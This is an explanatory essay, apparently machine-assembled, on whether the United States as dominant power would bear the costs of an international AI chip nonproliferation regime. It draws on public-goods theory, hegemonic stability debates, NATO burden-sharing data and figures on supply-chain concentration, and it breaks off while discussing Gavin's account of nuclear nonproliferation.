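# Whether a dominant power would pay for AI nonproliferation, and why

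## The question: who pays for other states' restraint

A nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, agencies, export rules and penalties that keeps a dangerous technology from spreading to more actors. The best-known one is built around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Artificial intelligence has no such treaty, but the United States has controlled exports of advanced chips since 2022, and there are a growing number of proposals for more international arrangements.

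A nonproliferation regime is expensive, and if its controls hold, a country that contributed nothing is about as safe as the country that paid for everything. Each government would therefore prefer that another one paid. If all of them wait, no regime gets built, even though all of them would be better off with one. Yet nuclear controls exist, and the United States has paid much of their cost for more than half a century. Whether it would do the same for AI depends a good deal on why it paid for nuclear controls.

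Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from economics. A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one user's enjoyment does not reduce. A levee, for example, protects every house behind it. Free riding is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it, as a homeowner does by giving nothing toward the levee's repairs. An excludable benefit is one that the provider can withhold from those who do not pay or comply, as a power company can disconnect a customer who ignores its bills. A dominant power, or hegemon, is a state with far more material power than any other in the domain in question. It is like a factory that owns most of the land behind the levee, has the money to build, would lose the most in a flood, and can make life difficult for neighbors who refuse to contribute. Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that international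 order and cooperation depend on one such state to supply or enforce them.

Like a levee, safety from a spreading weapon mostly protects states whether or not they help pay for it. But nonproliferation regimes usually also provide benefits that can be withheld, such as reactor technology for states that accept inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that members could bar outsiders from renting AI chips through the cloud and from using AI models over the internet. A leading state that controls such benefits can demand money or compliance in exchange.

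### Nonproliferation and arms control

Nonproliferation keeps a capability from spreading to new holders, while arms control limits those who already have it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deals almost entirely with nonproliferation. Its only arms control provision is Article VI, in which the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The limits on American and Russian warheads came from separate treaties between the two countries.

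Proposals for AI often combine nonproliferation and arms control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Two combine export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which keep the technology from newcomers, with caps on chip production, which would bind the countries that already make chips. Four would require approval from an authority before a training run. A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, do most frontier training, so this requirement would mainly restrict the leaders.

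A leader that only keeps others out spends money and loses sales, but it keeps or even extends its lead. If it also accepts caps on itself, it gives up part of that lead. Its willingness to pay for export controls is therefore a poor guide to whether it would accept a treaty that limits everyone.

### The five parts of the bill

The cost of a regime lands in several places, and only some of it ever appears in a government budget.

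Operating cost does appear. It covers inspectors, licensing officers, monitoring equipment and laboratories. In the nuclear case, it pays for the IAEA staff who count fuel rods and check seals, and for the laboratory outside Vienna that analyzes their samples. An AI regime would need much the same. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare call for on-site inspectors, and seven call for a registry of chip locations.

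Forgone trade is the sales and market share that a state's firms lose to export controls. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 cut off American nuclear exports to countries that refused IAEA inspection of all their nuclear facilities. Shipments of American fuel to India's Tarapur power station ended within a few years, and France took over the supply. In the chip trade, the loss can fall on an ally's company. Washington has pressed the Dutch government to withhold licenses for exports to China by ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China was ASML's biggest market in 2025, according to Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs. The chip industry's lost sales already run to billions of dollars.

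Some states will hold back only in return for an inducement, meaning aid, technology, security guarantees or market access. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in exchange for two power reactors and yearly shipments of fuel oil. American diplomats negotiated the deal, and South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the cost of the reactors. The nearest thing in AI is probably Pax Silica, the Trump administration's coalition for securing the AI supply chain, which is supposed to come with an investment consortium. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, welcomes the coalition but adds that how it will work in practice remains to be seen. Because Pax Silica aims to secure supply, it counts as an inducement only as far as its members also agree to keep chips and equipment from others.

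Enforcement cost is the cost to the enforcer of punishing or coercing states that do not comply. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and the cost of that raid includes the risk of retaliation as well as the fuel and the bombs. For AI, enforcement has so far mostly meant pursuing smugglers. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of reports from the research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. A few customs officers could not be expected to catch anywhere near even the low end of that range. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect: Epoch AI pieced it together from named smuggling cases and reporters' accounts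 of the resale market inside China.

Finally, the leader can restrain itself by accepting limits on its own use of the technology. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and the prospect of a worldwide test ban helped persuade other governments to extend the nonproliferation treaty indefinitely in 1995. The AI equivalent would be for the United States to accept production caps or let an outside authority veto its training runs. No international agreement yet imposes such limits.

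These burdens fall on different groups. Taxpayers fund the inspectors and the bombers, companies lose revenue from forgone trade, and self-restraint limits the armed forces and laboratories that wanted to use the technology. A government can readily accept one of these burdens and refuse another outright.

### Why the controls aim at chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, meaning the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run models. Nearly all serious proposals for international control target compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard explanation, which rests on four properties of compute.

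Compute is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Compute is also excludable, because a developer must own a chip or rent time on it, and whoever physically holds the chip can disconnect it. Two users cannot occupy the same chip at the same moment, so in economic terms compute is close to an ordinary private good. Chips have measurable speed and memory, anyone with access to them can count them, and only a few firms make them.

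Knowledge has almost none of these properties. Once a research paper is public, people can copy it endlessly, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model falls somewhere in between. Its owner can keep it secret, but a thief needs only one copy, and running that copy takes far less compute than training did. Nuclear controls rest on a similar judgment. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, and the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and can be weighed.

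An outside group with no legal powers can already account for most of the world's frontier AI chips on paper. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the total at 20.2 million, in figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, these numbers come mainly from chip vendors' reported revenue and analysts' estimates, and the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. The researchers could match only 15 percent of the total to identified buildings, though they looked only for large and visible ones. Locating every chip would require the registry and the inspectors, and somebody would have to pay for them.

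### Who holds the chip supply chain

Making an AI chip takes many steps. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialized software. A factory prints them onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to draw very small features. Another plant packages the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds it data. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated the suppliers are at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

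| Step | Who holds it | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Three firms, two American and one German-owned | 74% | 2,030 |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | about 86% | no figure |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Fabrication of leading-edge chips | Taiwan, chiefly the manufacturer TSMC | 92% | no figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
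| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 |
| Primary gallium | China | 99% | 9,804 |

Most of these are market figures for 2025, but Akimitsu takes Taiwan's share of fabrication from research published in 2021. TSMC has been expanding in Arizona with American subsidies. Späth still expects TSMC's most advanced processes to stay in Taiwan, because the island's irreplaceable factories help deter a Chinese attack.

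The United States leads in AI chip design. Most of the market that Nvidia does not hold belongs to other American companies, chiefly AMD and Broadcom, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. It expects Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Buyers that Washington shuts out cannot easily go elsewhere, because all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out by the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

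The United States also has leverage over foreign firms. ASML's machines contain critical American components, and Späth describes how Washington threatened to cut off those parts to sway the Dutch government. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI compute to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded the caps, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) judges that the episode showed other countries that the United States is able and willing to control access to compute.

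This makes the United States the obvious candidate to pay. No regime based on chips could work without it, its companies sell most of the goods that the controls would block, and it has the largest lead to protect. But it cannot close the supply chain alone. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each have companies that could undo American policy if they were determined to sell, so Washington has to persuade or compel those countries, and either would cost it something.

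China also has leverage over the chip supply chain. It began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu shows why such a ban does more harm than a price increase. When an input's price rises by some percentage, the product's cost rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the total cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add about a tenth of one percent, but a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium has no product to sell. The United States therefore has the most leverage in the chain, but not all of it, and only while the concentration lasts. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to preserve that concentration as "a governance asset" for this reason.

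Scholars and officials disagree about whether a dominant power will pay for other states' restraint. Some think a large enough state gains so much from a nonproliferation regime that it will pay the whole cost alone and tolerate free riders. Others, more suspicious, think the leader pays because the regime protects its own advantage, and that it uses its power to make other states cover much of the cost. A third group thinks no single state gains enough to pay for a regime alone, so one appears only when a few major powers agree to share the cost. Still others think the domestic companies, legislators and voters who stand to win or lose determine how much their government will spend.

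## The view that a large enough state will pay alone

The idea that one large state will pay for everyone started as an argument about groups of people. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) challenged social scientists' long-held assumption that people with a common interest will act together to further it. It argued that even if every member of a group is rational and stands to gain, each is tempted to free ride. In a large group, one person's dues also make no visible difference to the result, so nobody contributes unless forced to or offered a separate reward, which is why governments collect taxes instead of asking for donations.

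Small groups sometimes escape this problem, especially when one member is much bigger than the rest. Suppose some property owners want a tax cut. The owner of a vast estate would save far more than the owner of a cottage, perhaps enough to justify hiring lobbyists on his own, and the cottage owners would then get their tax cut for nothing. Olson called a group privileged if it has a member who gains enough to pay alone.

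The world's governments may be an example, since there are only about 200 of them and a handful are vastly larger than the rest. Olson suggested that the argument could help explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of the United Nations and NATO, and why neutrality appeals to many small ones.

### The condition for paying alone

A state will pay the whole cost of a shared good if its own share of the benefit exceeds that cost. Suppose a nonproliferation regime is worth 100 to the world, and the leading state gets 30 of this. If the regime costs 20, the leader pays and gains 10, and the other states get the remaining 70 for free. If it costs 40, the leader refuses because it would lose 10, even though the world as a whole would gain 60.

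The leader does not consider the benefit to other states when deciding whether to pay, so it may pay without being generous, or refuse while agreeing that the regime is worthwhile. It would like the others to contribute, but Olson doubted that it could gain much by bargaining, because its main threat is to stop paying. In the case where the regime costs 20, carrying out this threat would leave the leader 10 worse off, and the smaller states know that.

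A state's dominance in AI raises both the benefit and the cost of nonproliferation. The United States has the largest lead to protect, but its companies would also lose much of the forgone trade. A country with a tenth of the chip market would have a smaller lead to protect and fewer sales to lose.

### Why a leader that pays still pays too little

In the example above, the leader pays for the whole regime or none of it, but governments can usually choose how much to spend. The first hundred inspectors probably do more good than the tenth hundred. To represent this, let the total benefit to all states be 2β√G, where G is the amount spent and β measures how valuable the regime is. Doubling the benefit then takes four times the spending.

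One more dollar of spending brings the world a benefit of β/√G, the derivative of 2β√G. Spending is efficient when the last dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit, so β/√G = 1 and the efficient amount is G = β².

A leader that pays alone counts only its own share of the benefit, s. When spending is G, one more dollar brings the leader sβ/√G, so it stops spending at G = (sβ)², where that return falls to one dollar. The efficient amount is β², so the leader buys a fraction s² of it. A leader with a 30 percent share buys 9 percent of the efficient amount.

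Smaller states then give nothing. If β is 10, the efficient amount is 100 and the leader spends 9. Another dollar would then create 10/√9, or about $3.33, of benefit worldwide. A state with a 10 percent share would get 33 cents of this, so it would lose 67 cents by giving that dollar. Even a state with a 29 percent share would get back only 97 cents. Without the leader, the state with the 10 percent share would spend 1, but it already benefits from the 9 the leader spends.

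| Leader's share of the benefit | Spending, as a share of the efficient amount | World's net gain, as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% |

The last column is less alarming than the middle one because the first dollars spent bring the most benefit. The leader's spending of 9 produces a total benefit of 60 and a net gain of 51, compared with a net gain of 100 at the efficient amount.

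Even a large state may pay nothing if the first dollars achieve little. Olson thought that the first unit of a shared good usually costs more than later ones, because somebody has to set up an organization first. In the example, the leader gets 18 in benefits for spending 9, a profit of 9. If creating the regime also required a setup cost of 10, the leader would buy nothing, even though the world could still gain 90. Chip controls may have this problem. If a regime covered half of the world's advanced chip factories and the other half had spare capacity, buyers could switch to those.

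### What NATO's budgets show

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) tested this idea on NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. If the alliance deters an attack, it protects all of its members, and once it is defending Germany and France, it can defend Belgium at almost no extra cost. They reasoned that larger members value this protection more in absolute terms, so they would spend a larger percentage of their income on defense.

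They ranked 14 NATO countries by gross national product (GNP) in 1964 and by the percentage of GNP each spent on defense. The United States was first on both lists, spending 9.0 percent. Germany spent 5.5 percent, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49, just high enough to be statistically significant with so few countries. For 1960 it was 0.635. Differences in income per person did not explain the pattern.

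The result depends heavily on a few countries. Leaving the United States out of the 1964 table lowers the correlation to 0.36, which is no longer significant. Leaving out Portugal instead raises it to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest defense burden, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. Olson and Zeckhauser had anticipated such cases, arguing that military forces that serve a country's own purposes are partly a private good, and that a government will pay for those even when its allies pay for everything else.

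The smaller allies also paid much more than the simple formula implies. The United States had 60 percent of the group's combined GNP. If it also received 60 percent of the benefit, it should have paid for everything, but by the same table it paid about 71 percent of the group's defense spending. Private benefits explain part of the gap, and income effects explain another part. A country that has already spent 9 percent of its income on defense becomes reluctant to spend more, while an ally that gets most of its protection free has money left over and may spend some of it on more defense.

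Free riding should mostly disappear in an all-out war or a time of extreme insecurity. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a country may then put everything it can spare into defense regardless of what its allies do. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American power grew. A government that thought AI threatened its survival might similarly keep contributing to a regime that the United States was already funding, but few governments seem that worried yet.

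#### A different way of sharing the bill

Olson and Zeckhauser also looked at NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. The members had negotiated fixed percentages for these facilities, so each ally paid part of the cost of anything the alliance built. The United States paid 37 percent of the total in 1960, although it accounted for about 74 percent of the members' military budgets that year. The larger allies spent a smaller percentage of their income on these facilities than the smaller ones did.

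The formula shows why this arrangement helps. Suppose the state that gets 10 percent of the benefit must now pay 10 cents of every dollar the group spends. When the group has spent 9, another dollar brings that state 33 cents and costs it 10. It will vote for more spending until the total reaches 100, the efficient amount. The leader, which pays 30 cents of every dollar and gets 30 percent of the benefit, wants the same total.

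The NATO evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of the pipelines and depots were in continental Europe and became the property of the countries where they stood, which gave those countries good reason to pay. Fixed percentages also work only if every member accepts them and then pays. Olson and Zeckhauser checked whether members pay at the United Nations, which already charges by a formula. Among 97 members in 1961, larger economies tended to pay a larger share of what they owed, with a rank correlation of 0.40.

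Their results on foreign aid were mixed. In 1960 the richer donors clearly gave a larger percentage of their income, but the correlation for 1962 was not statistically significant. Many donors cared mainly about their own former colonies, which made much of this aid closer to a private good.

#### Later tests

Todd Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that the link between the size of a NATO ally's economy and its defense burden held in the early and mid-1960s and then faded. They pointed to a change in strategy. NATO had relied on the American threat of nuclear retaliation, which protected every member at once, but in 1967 it adopted flexible response, a doctrine that relied more on conventional troops. A division stationed in Norway does little to protect Turkey, so each ally got more private benefit from its own army and had more reason to pay for it.

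More recent studies find widespread free riding, but not always by the states Olson's argument predicts. Justin George and Todd Sandler studied NATO budgets from 1968 to 2015 and found that members tended to spend less when their allies spent more. In 2015, Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer estimated how each of the smaller NATO allies responded to changes in American and Soviet spending. They found that free riding was widespread, but that the smallest allies did not free ride more than the middle-sized ones. In 2021, Joshua Alley studied alliances since 1919, including those outside NATO, and found little general support for the idea that larger members carry a disproportionate burden.

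Geography now seems to matter at least as much as size. By NATO's estimates for 2025, Poland spent about 4.5 percent of its GDP on defense, Lithuania 4 percent and Latvia 3.7 percent, all more than the 3.2 percent the United States spent. All three border Russia. Spain, Portugal and Belgium, which are far from Russian troops, spent about 2 percent, the minimum the alliance agreed on in 2014. The United States still accounted for roughly three fifths of the alliance's military spending, although some of that money pays for forces in Asia.

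The evidence from alliances therefore supports a modest version of Olson's argument. A dominant state often carries most of the cost of a shared good while others free-ride. But smaller states also pay, sometimes heavily, when they feel threatened themselves or get a separate benefit in return. How much a state pays depends on its share of the benefit, which GDP indicates only roughly.

### Kindleberger and the Great Depression

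Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped design the Marshall Plan, applied this reasoning to the world economy in his 1973 book *The World in Depression*. He saw economic stability as a public good that small countries will not supply, because they know their own efforts will hardly affect it. He concluded that the world economy needed a single country to stabilize it.

Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his list of what that country had to do:

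- Keep its market open to distress goods, the products that foreign sellers have to unload when prices collapse.
- Lend abroad over the long term, and lend more when business is bad, so that borrowers do not lose their loans and their customers at the same time.
- Discount in a crisis, which means lending cash against sound assets to banks that are running out of it.

The 1986 edition of the book added two more tasks, keeping exchange rates fairly stable and coordinating the economic policies of the major countries.

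Britain had done much of this before 1914. Kindleberger argued that by the Depression it was no longer able to, and that the United States was unwilling. Britain's economy was in relative decline by the 1920s, and it had spent much of its foreign wealth on the First World War. The United States had the money but did close to the opposite of what Kindleberger's list required. American lending to Europe fell sharply in 1928, when investors found better returns in the booming New York stock market. In 1930 Congress raised tariffs that were already high. When Austria's largest bank failed in 1931, nobody lent enough to contain the damage. German banks had deposits in Vienna, and London's merchant banks had lent heavily to Germany, so the panic spread from Austria to Germany and then to London.

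Britain then gave up the role altogether. It left the gold standard in September 1931 and turned to trade with its empire. As Kirkus Reviews (1973) summarized the book, Britain wanted the freedom to manage its own currency, while the United States put domestic demands first.

The American refusal counts against the view that a large enough state will pay. The United States already had the world's largest economy by a wide margin, and its output fell by more than a quarter in the Depression. Paying for stability would almost certainly have been cheaper. According to Eichengreen and DeLong, the country failed to act because it had not yet realized that its role in the world economy had changed. Olson's condition should therefore be amended to say that a government pays when it believes its share of the benefit exceeds the cost and can get its legislature to agree. Nobody can yet say with much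 confidence how large the benefit of restricting AI would be, so a government could again underestimate it, or could overestimate it.

American behavior after 1945 fits the theory much better. The United States opened its market, lent and gave away billions of dollars through the Marshall Plan, and anchored the world's exchange rates to the dollar. But the world had also learned from the 1930s. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) lists both American leadership and the growth of economic knowledge as possible reasons the second postwar period went better than the first. Comparing these two periods alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

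### Britain's nineteenth-century record

The claim that a stable world economy needs a dominant state rests on very few cases. Its proponents cite Britain before 1914 and the United States after 1945 as dominant states that brought stability, and the years between the wars as an example of what happens without one. If Britain does not fit, the United States is the only positive case left.

Within a decade of Kindleberger's book, Keohane (1982) noted in *The demand for international regimes* that researchers were questioning whether nineteenth-century Britain had been hegemonic "in a meaningful sense." Britain opened its own market and kept it open, but Germany raised its tariffs in 1879, France followed in 1892, and American tariffs stayed high for most of the period. Britain did not pay these countries to lower their tariffs or punish them for raising tariffs.

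Britain's management of the gold standard, under which governments fixed the value of their currencies in gold, is also a doubtful example of one country stabilizing a system alone. When the London bank Barings nearly collapsed in 1890, Britain needed its rivals' help to survive the crisis, and the Bank of England had to borrow gold from France and buy more from Russia.

Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, gives a reason why a dominant state might tolerate rule-breakers. In his model, two countries share a common currency standard, and either can devalue to take sales from the other. Each devaluation also damages confidence in the system, which hurts each country in proportion to its size. Suppose a devaluation wins 3 in sales and does 10 in damage. A country with a fifth of the world economy bears only 2 of the damage, so it gains 1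 if the other doesn't retaliate. The larger country could win back the 3 by devaluing too, but that would do another 10 in damage, of which it would bear 8, so it doesn't retaliate. If the countries were equal in size, each would bear 5 of the damage from any devaluation, so neither would devalue.

In this model, a dominant country keeps the rules itself but cannot make others keep them. The most stable arrangement is between countries of similar size, which is nearly the reverse of Kindleberger's conclusion. Eichengreen accepts that a dominant economy has helped to stabilize the monetary system more than once, but he finds that negotiation among governments was central even then. He also thinks that continuing to stabilize the system tends to gradually weaken a leader's ability to do so.

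In the model, the large country can punish others only in a way that also hurts itself. A nonproliferation leader may have better options. Refusing to sell AI chips to a single small state costs the United States very little and leaves the controls on everyone else in place. Eichengreen's argument is therefore stronger against a regime whose leader can punish only by abandoning it than against one whose leader can cut off offenders individually.

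### How dominant a state has to be

Kindleberger and the political scientists who developed his idea never settled how much power a state needs to count as a hegemon. Webb and Krasner (1989) show in *Hegemonic stability theory* that, as a result, writers who agreed that the United States had been a hegemon after the Second World War disagreed about when it stopped being one. Krasner had earlier dated its serious decline from as early as 1960, Kindleberger placed the end of its hegemony somewhere between 1963 and 1971, and Robert Gilpin thought the decline had begun after the mid-1960s.

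The measures that they used do not settle the question, because they moved by very different amounts.

| American share of | Early value | Value in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 58% (1953) | 40% |
| World trade | 33% (1948) | 28% |
| World monetary reserves | 50% (1950) | 14% |

The United States had lost its dominance in reserves, while its share of trade had slipped a little but was still the largest. Most of the decline on all three measures came before the early 1970s, and the American position changed little after that.

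Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner warned in the 1970s that American decline would make the world economy less open and less stable. Webb and Krasner found that trade had kept growing faster than output and that flows of money between countries had increased dramatically. Oil prices and exchange rates had caused trouble, but the system had not collapsed. Defenders of the theory can reply, perhaps correctly, that the United States was still a hegemon in 1986. But if nobody knows in advance how far a hegemon must decline before the system suffers, almost any outcome can be made to fit the theory.

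Olson's condition sets a different threshold for each good. If the total benefit of a regime is 100, a state that gets 30 percent of it is dominant enough to pay for a regime that costs 20 but not one that costs 40. A state with a 15 percent share would be dominant enough if the regime cost only 10. A large share of output, trade or compute does not by itself show that a country will pay. Predicting that requires estimating what a particular regime would cost the leader and what the leader would gain from it, and the nuclear treaty is the only major case with several decades of evidence on both.

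## The view that the leader pays for its own advantage and passes on the bill

In Olson's account, a large state pays for a good that it shares with everyone else. The more suspicious view is that a leader pays for other states' restraint because that restraint helps it stay ahead.

Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) gave the best-known version of this argument. He wrote that the strongest members of every social system impose rules on the weaker ones to advance their own interests. The Persian empire set the rules of trade for its neighbors and settled their disputes. The treaties that ended Europe's great wars redistributed territory and penalized the losers.

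Gilpin agreed with Kindleberger that dominant states supply public goods, but thought they do so "in exchange for revenue." Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 kept a relative peace, promoted free trade and managed the world's money. They did so because the returns from a secure status quo, foreign investment and a working monetary system exceeded the costs. Other states that were willing and able to take advantage of the arrangement also benefited. But Gilpin ranked victory in the last great war first among the reasons that weaker states accept a leader's rule. He thought shared values and gratitude for public goods usually mattered much less.

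Empires collected tribute. A modern hegemon more often profits from trade and investment under rules that it wrote, but sometimes it charges other countries directly. In the 1960s West Germany agreed to buy American weapons to offset the foreign-exchange cost of the American troops stationed there. American forces did most of the fighting in the Gulf War of 1991, but other governments, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, covered about $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion cost. The war also opened the way for United Nations inspectors to uncover and dismantle Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

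A leader that controls protection, credit or access to its market can withhold them from any ally that refuses to pay. This gives it a way to extract contributions like these, which Olson doubted a large state could do.

Gilpin did not expect any such arrangement to last, because technology and production spread and the leader's share of world power shrinks while the rules stay the same. In Gilpin's scheme, as Ikenberry describes it in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, rising states then try to change the order to suit themselves, and in the past they have often done so by war. A rising state would probably see a nonproliferation regime that a leader built around its own lead as one more rule to overturn.

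### Open trade as the leader's interest

Stephen Krasner made a similar argument about trade in his 1976 article "State Power and the Structure of International Trade." He assumed that governments want income, growth, social stability and political power, and asked how open trade affects each of these in countries of different sizes.

Krasner was most interested in how open trade affects power. If trade with a large country makes up 40 percent of a small country's economy but only 2 percent of the large one's, ending that trade would force the small country to find new buyers and suppliers for much of what it makes and uses, while barely affecting the large one. The large country can therefore threaten to close its market to get its way on other matters. If it is also more technically advanced than its partners, open markets give its newest industries more customers. From this, Krasner concluded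 that world trade would become more open while a hegemon is rising and less open as it declines.

He compared this prediction with tariffs, trade volumes and regional trade patterns since 1820.

| Period | Leading power | Trade became | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | More open | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, declining | Somewhat less open | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining | More open | No |
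| 1919–1939 | United States, rising | Less open | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | More open | Yes |
| 1960 to the 1970s | United States, declining | Stayed open | No |

The theory fits only three of the six periods, which is a poor result given that it was partly designed with them in mind. Krasner's explanation was that governments keep a policy until a crisis forces them to abandon it, and that companies and banks that profit from the policy defend it in the meantime. Britain kept free trade long after it had lost its lead, and the United States did not adopt the policy that suited its size until after the Second World War. If he was right, a leader's policy may take decades to reflect its interests, and a lead in AI might not last that long.

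### Why a leader might exploit its position instead

John Conybeare argued in 1984 that a state powerful enough to supply open trade is usually powerful enough to do better by restricting it. Suppose one country's firms make the world's entire supply of a machine part for $6 each. They compete with one another, so they sell it abroad at cost, and foreigners buy 100 million. Each extra dollar on the price cuts sales by 10 million. If the government taxes exports by $5 each, the price rises to $11, sales fall to 50 million, and the government collects $250 million from foreign buyers, the most such a tax could raise. The buyers lose $375 million, because they pay $5 more for each part they still buy and go without the other 50 million. The exporting country gains $250 million, and the world as a whole loses $125 million. A small producer that tried this would lose its customers to other sellers.

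A large importer can do the same with a tariff, because foreign sellers will cut their prices to keep its business. Conybeare also denied that open trade is a public good. A country can close its market to one partner and leave it open to another, so the benefit is excludable. He saw trade as closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by restricting trade while the other stays open, but both do worse if both restrict it than if both stay open. A large country may not fear retaliation much. Economists have known since the 1950s that a state with enough market power can come out of a tariff war better off than under free trade.

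Britain's losses from opening its market in the nineteenth century may have been small. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989) cites Deirdre McCloskey's estimate that Britain gave up at most 4 percent of national income by choosing free trade over the most profitable tariff. Douglas Irwin put the loss at about 0.5 percent in the very short run and much less after that. He found that Britain gained overall if its example persuaded other countries to cut their own tariffs.

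Gowa's main answer to Conybeare was that a leader has to think about the long run. A monopoly sometimes keeps its price low to discourage competitors from entering the market, because it would lose market power if customers could buy elsewhere. A dominant state might likewise hold back from using its full market power, because its smaller partners could otherwise form a customs union and bargain as one large economy.

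One objection is that the United States encouraged Western Europe to form such a union. Gowa replied that the union would probably have formed anyway, and that supporting it gave the United States influence over its rules. American companies, for example, could avoid European tariffs by building factories there. She acknowledged that her argument concerns a leader that cares only about economic gain, and that holding prices down may not work on competitors who understand why the monopolist is doing it.

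She also thought that Conybeare and other critics had overstated the importance of excludability. A government can deny market access to a cheater only if it knows who is cheating, and protection is easy to disguise as a subsidy or a safety standard. Each government's best policy also depends on what it expects the others to do. Treating free trade as a public good captured these real obstacles, though crudely. Chip controls face a similar problem, since a supplier must identify a smuggler before it can withhold chips from them.

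Gowa thought the theory's biggest flaw was that it ignored politics among states with no government above them. Trade makes both partners richer, and a rival can spend its gains on weapons. A government may therefore refuse a profitable sale, or sell to allies on easier terms than to enemies. The link between trade and military power is unusually direct for AI chips, because the buyer's armed forces can use the chips themselves.

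In running chip controls, the leader Conybeare describes would charge the highest price buyers would pay and sell to nearly anyone at that price. The leader Gowa describes would give allies easier terms so that they had no reason to develop other suppliers, and would refuse sales that strengthened a rival.

### Freedom of action and the bomb

The historian Francis Gavin argued in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States has pursued nuclear nonproliferation since 1945 as a grand strategy in its own right, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening the world economy. What he calls strategies of inhibition include treaties, alliances, arms sales, sanctions and the threat of preventive attack, and Washington has used them on friends as well as enemies. He argued that it wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and preserve its freedom of action.

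Gavin ranked these motives that August in *To Stem the Tide* (Gavin 2015), an essay defending the Iran nuclear deal, and put first the United States' desire to act as it pleased around the world. A nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, so the danger of a deliberate one was limited. But even a country as weak as North Korea could deter the United States from intervening against it by owning a few nuclear weapons. A country that can't intervene far from home has no such freedom to lose, so the benefit of nonproliferation goes mostly to the leader. In the *International Security* article, Gavin wrote that American policy was not driven by a wish to provide global security, though global security might be among its "welcome by-products."

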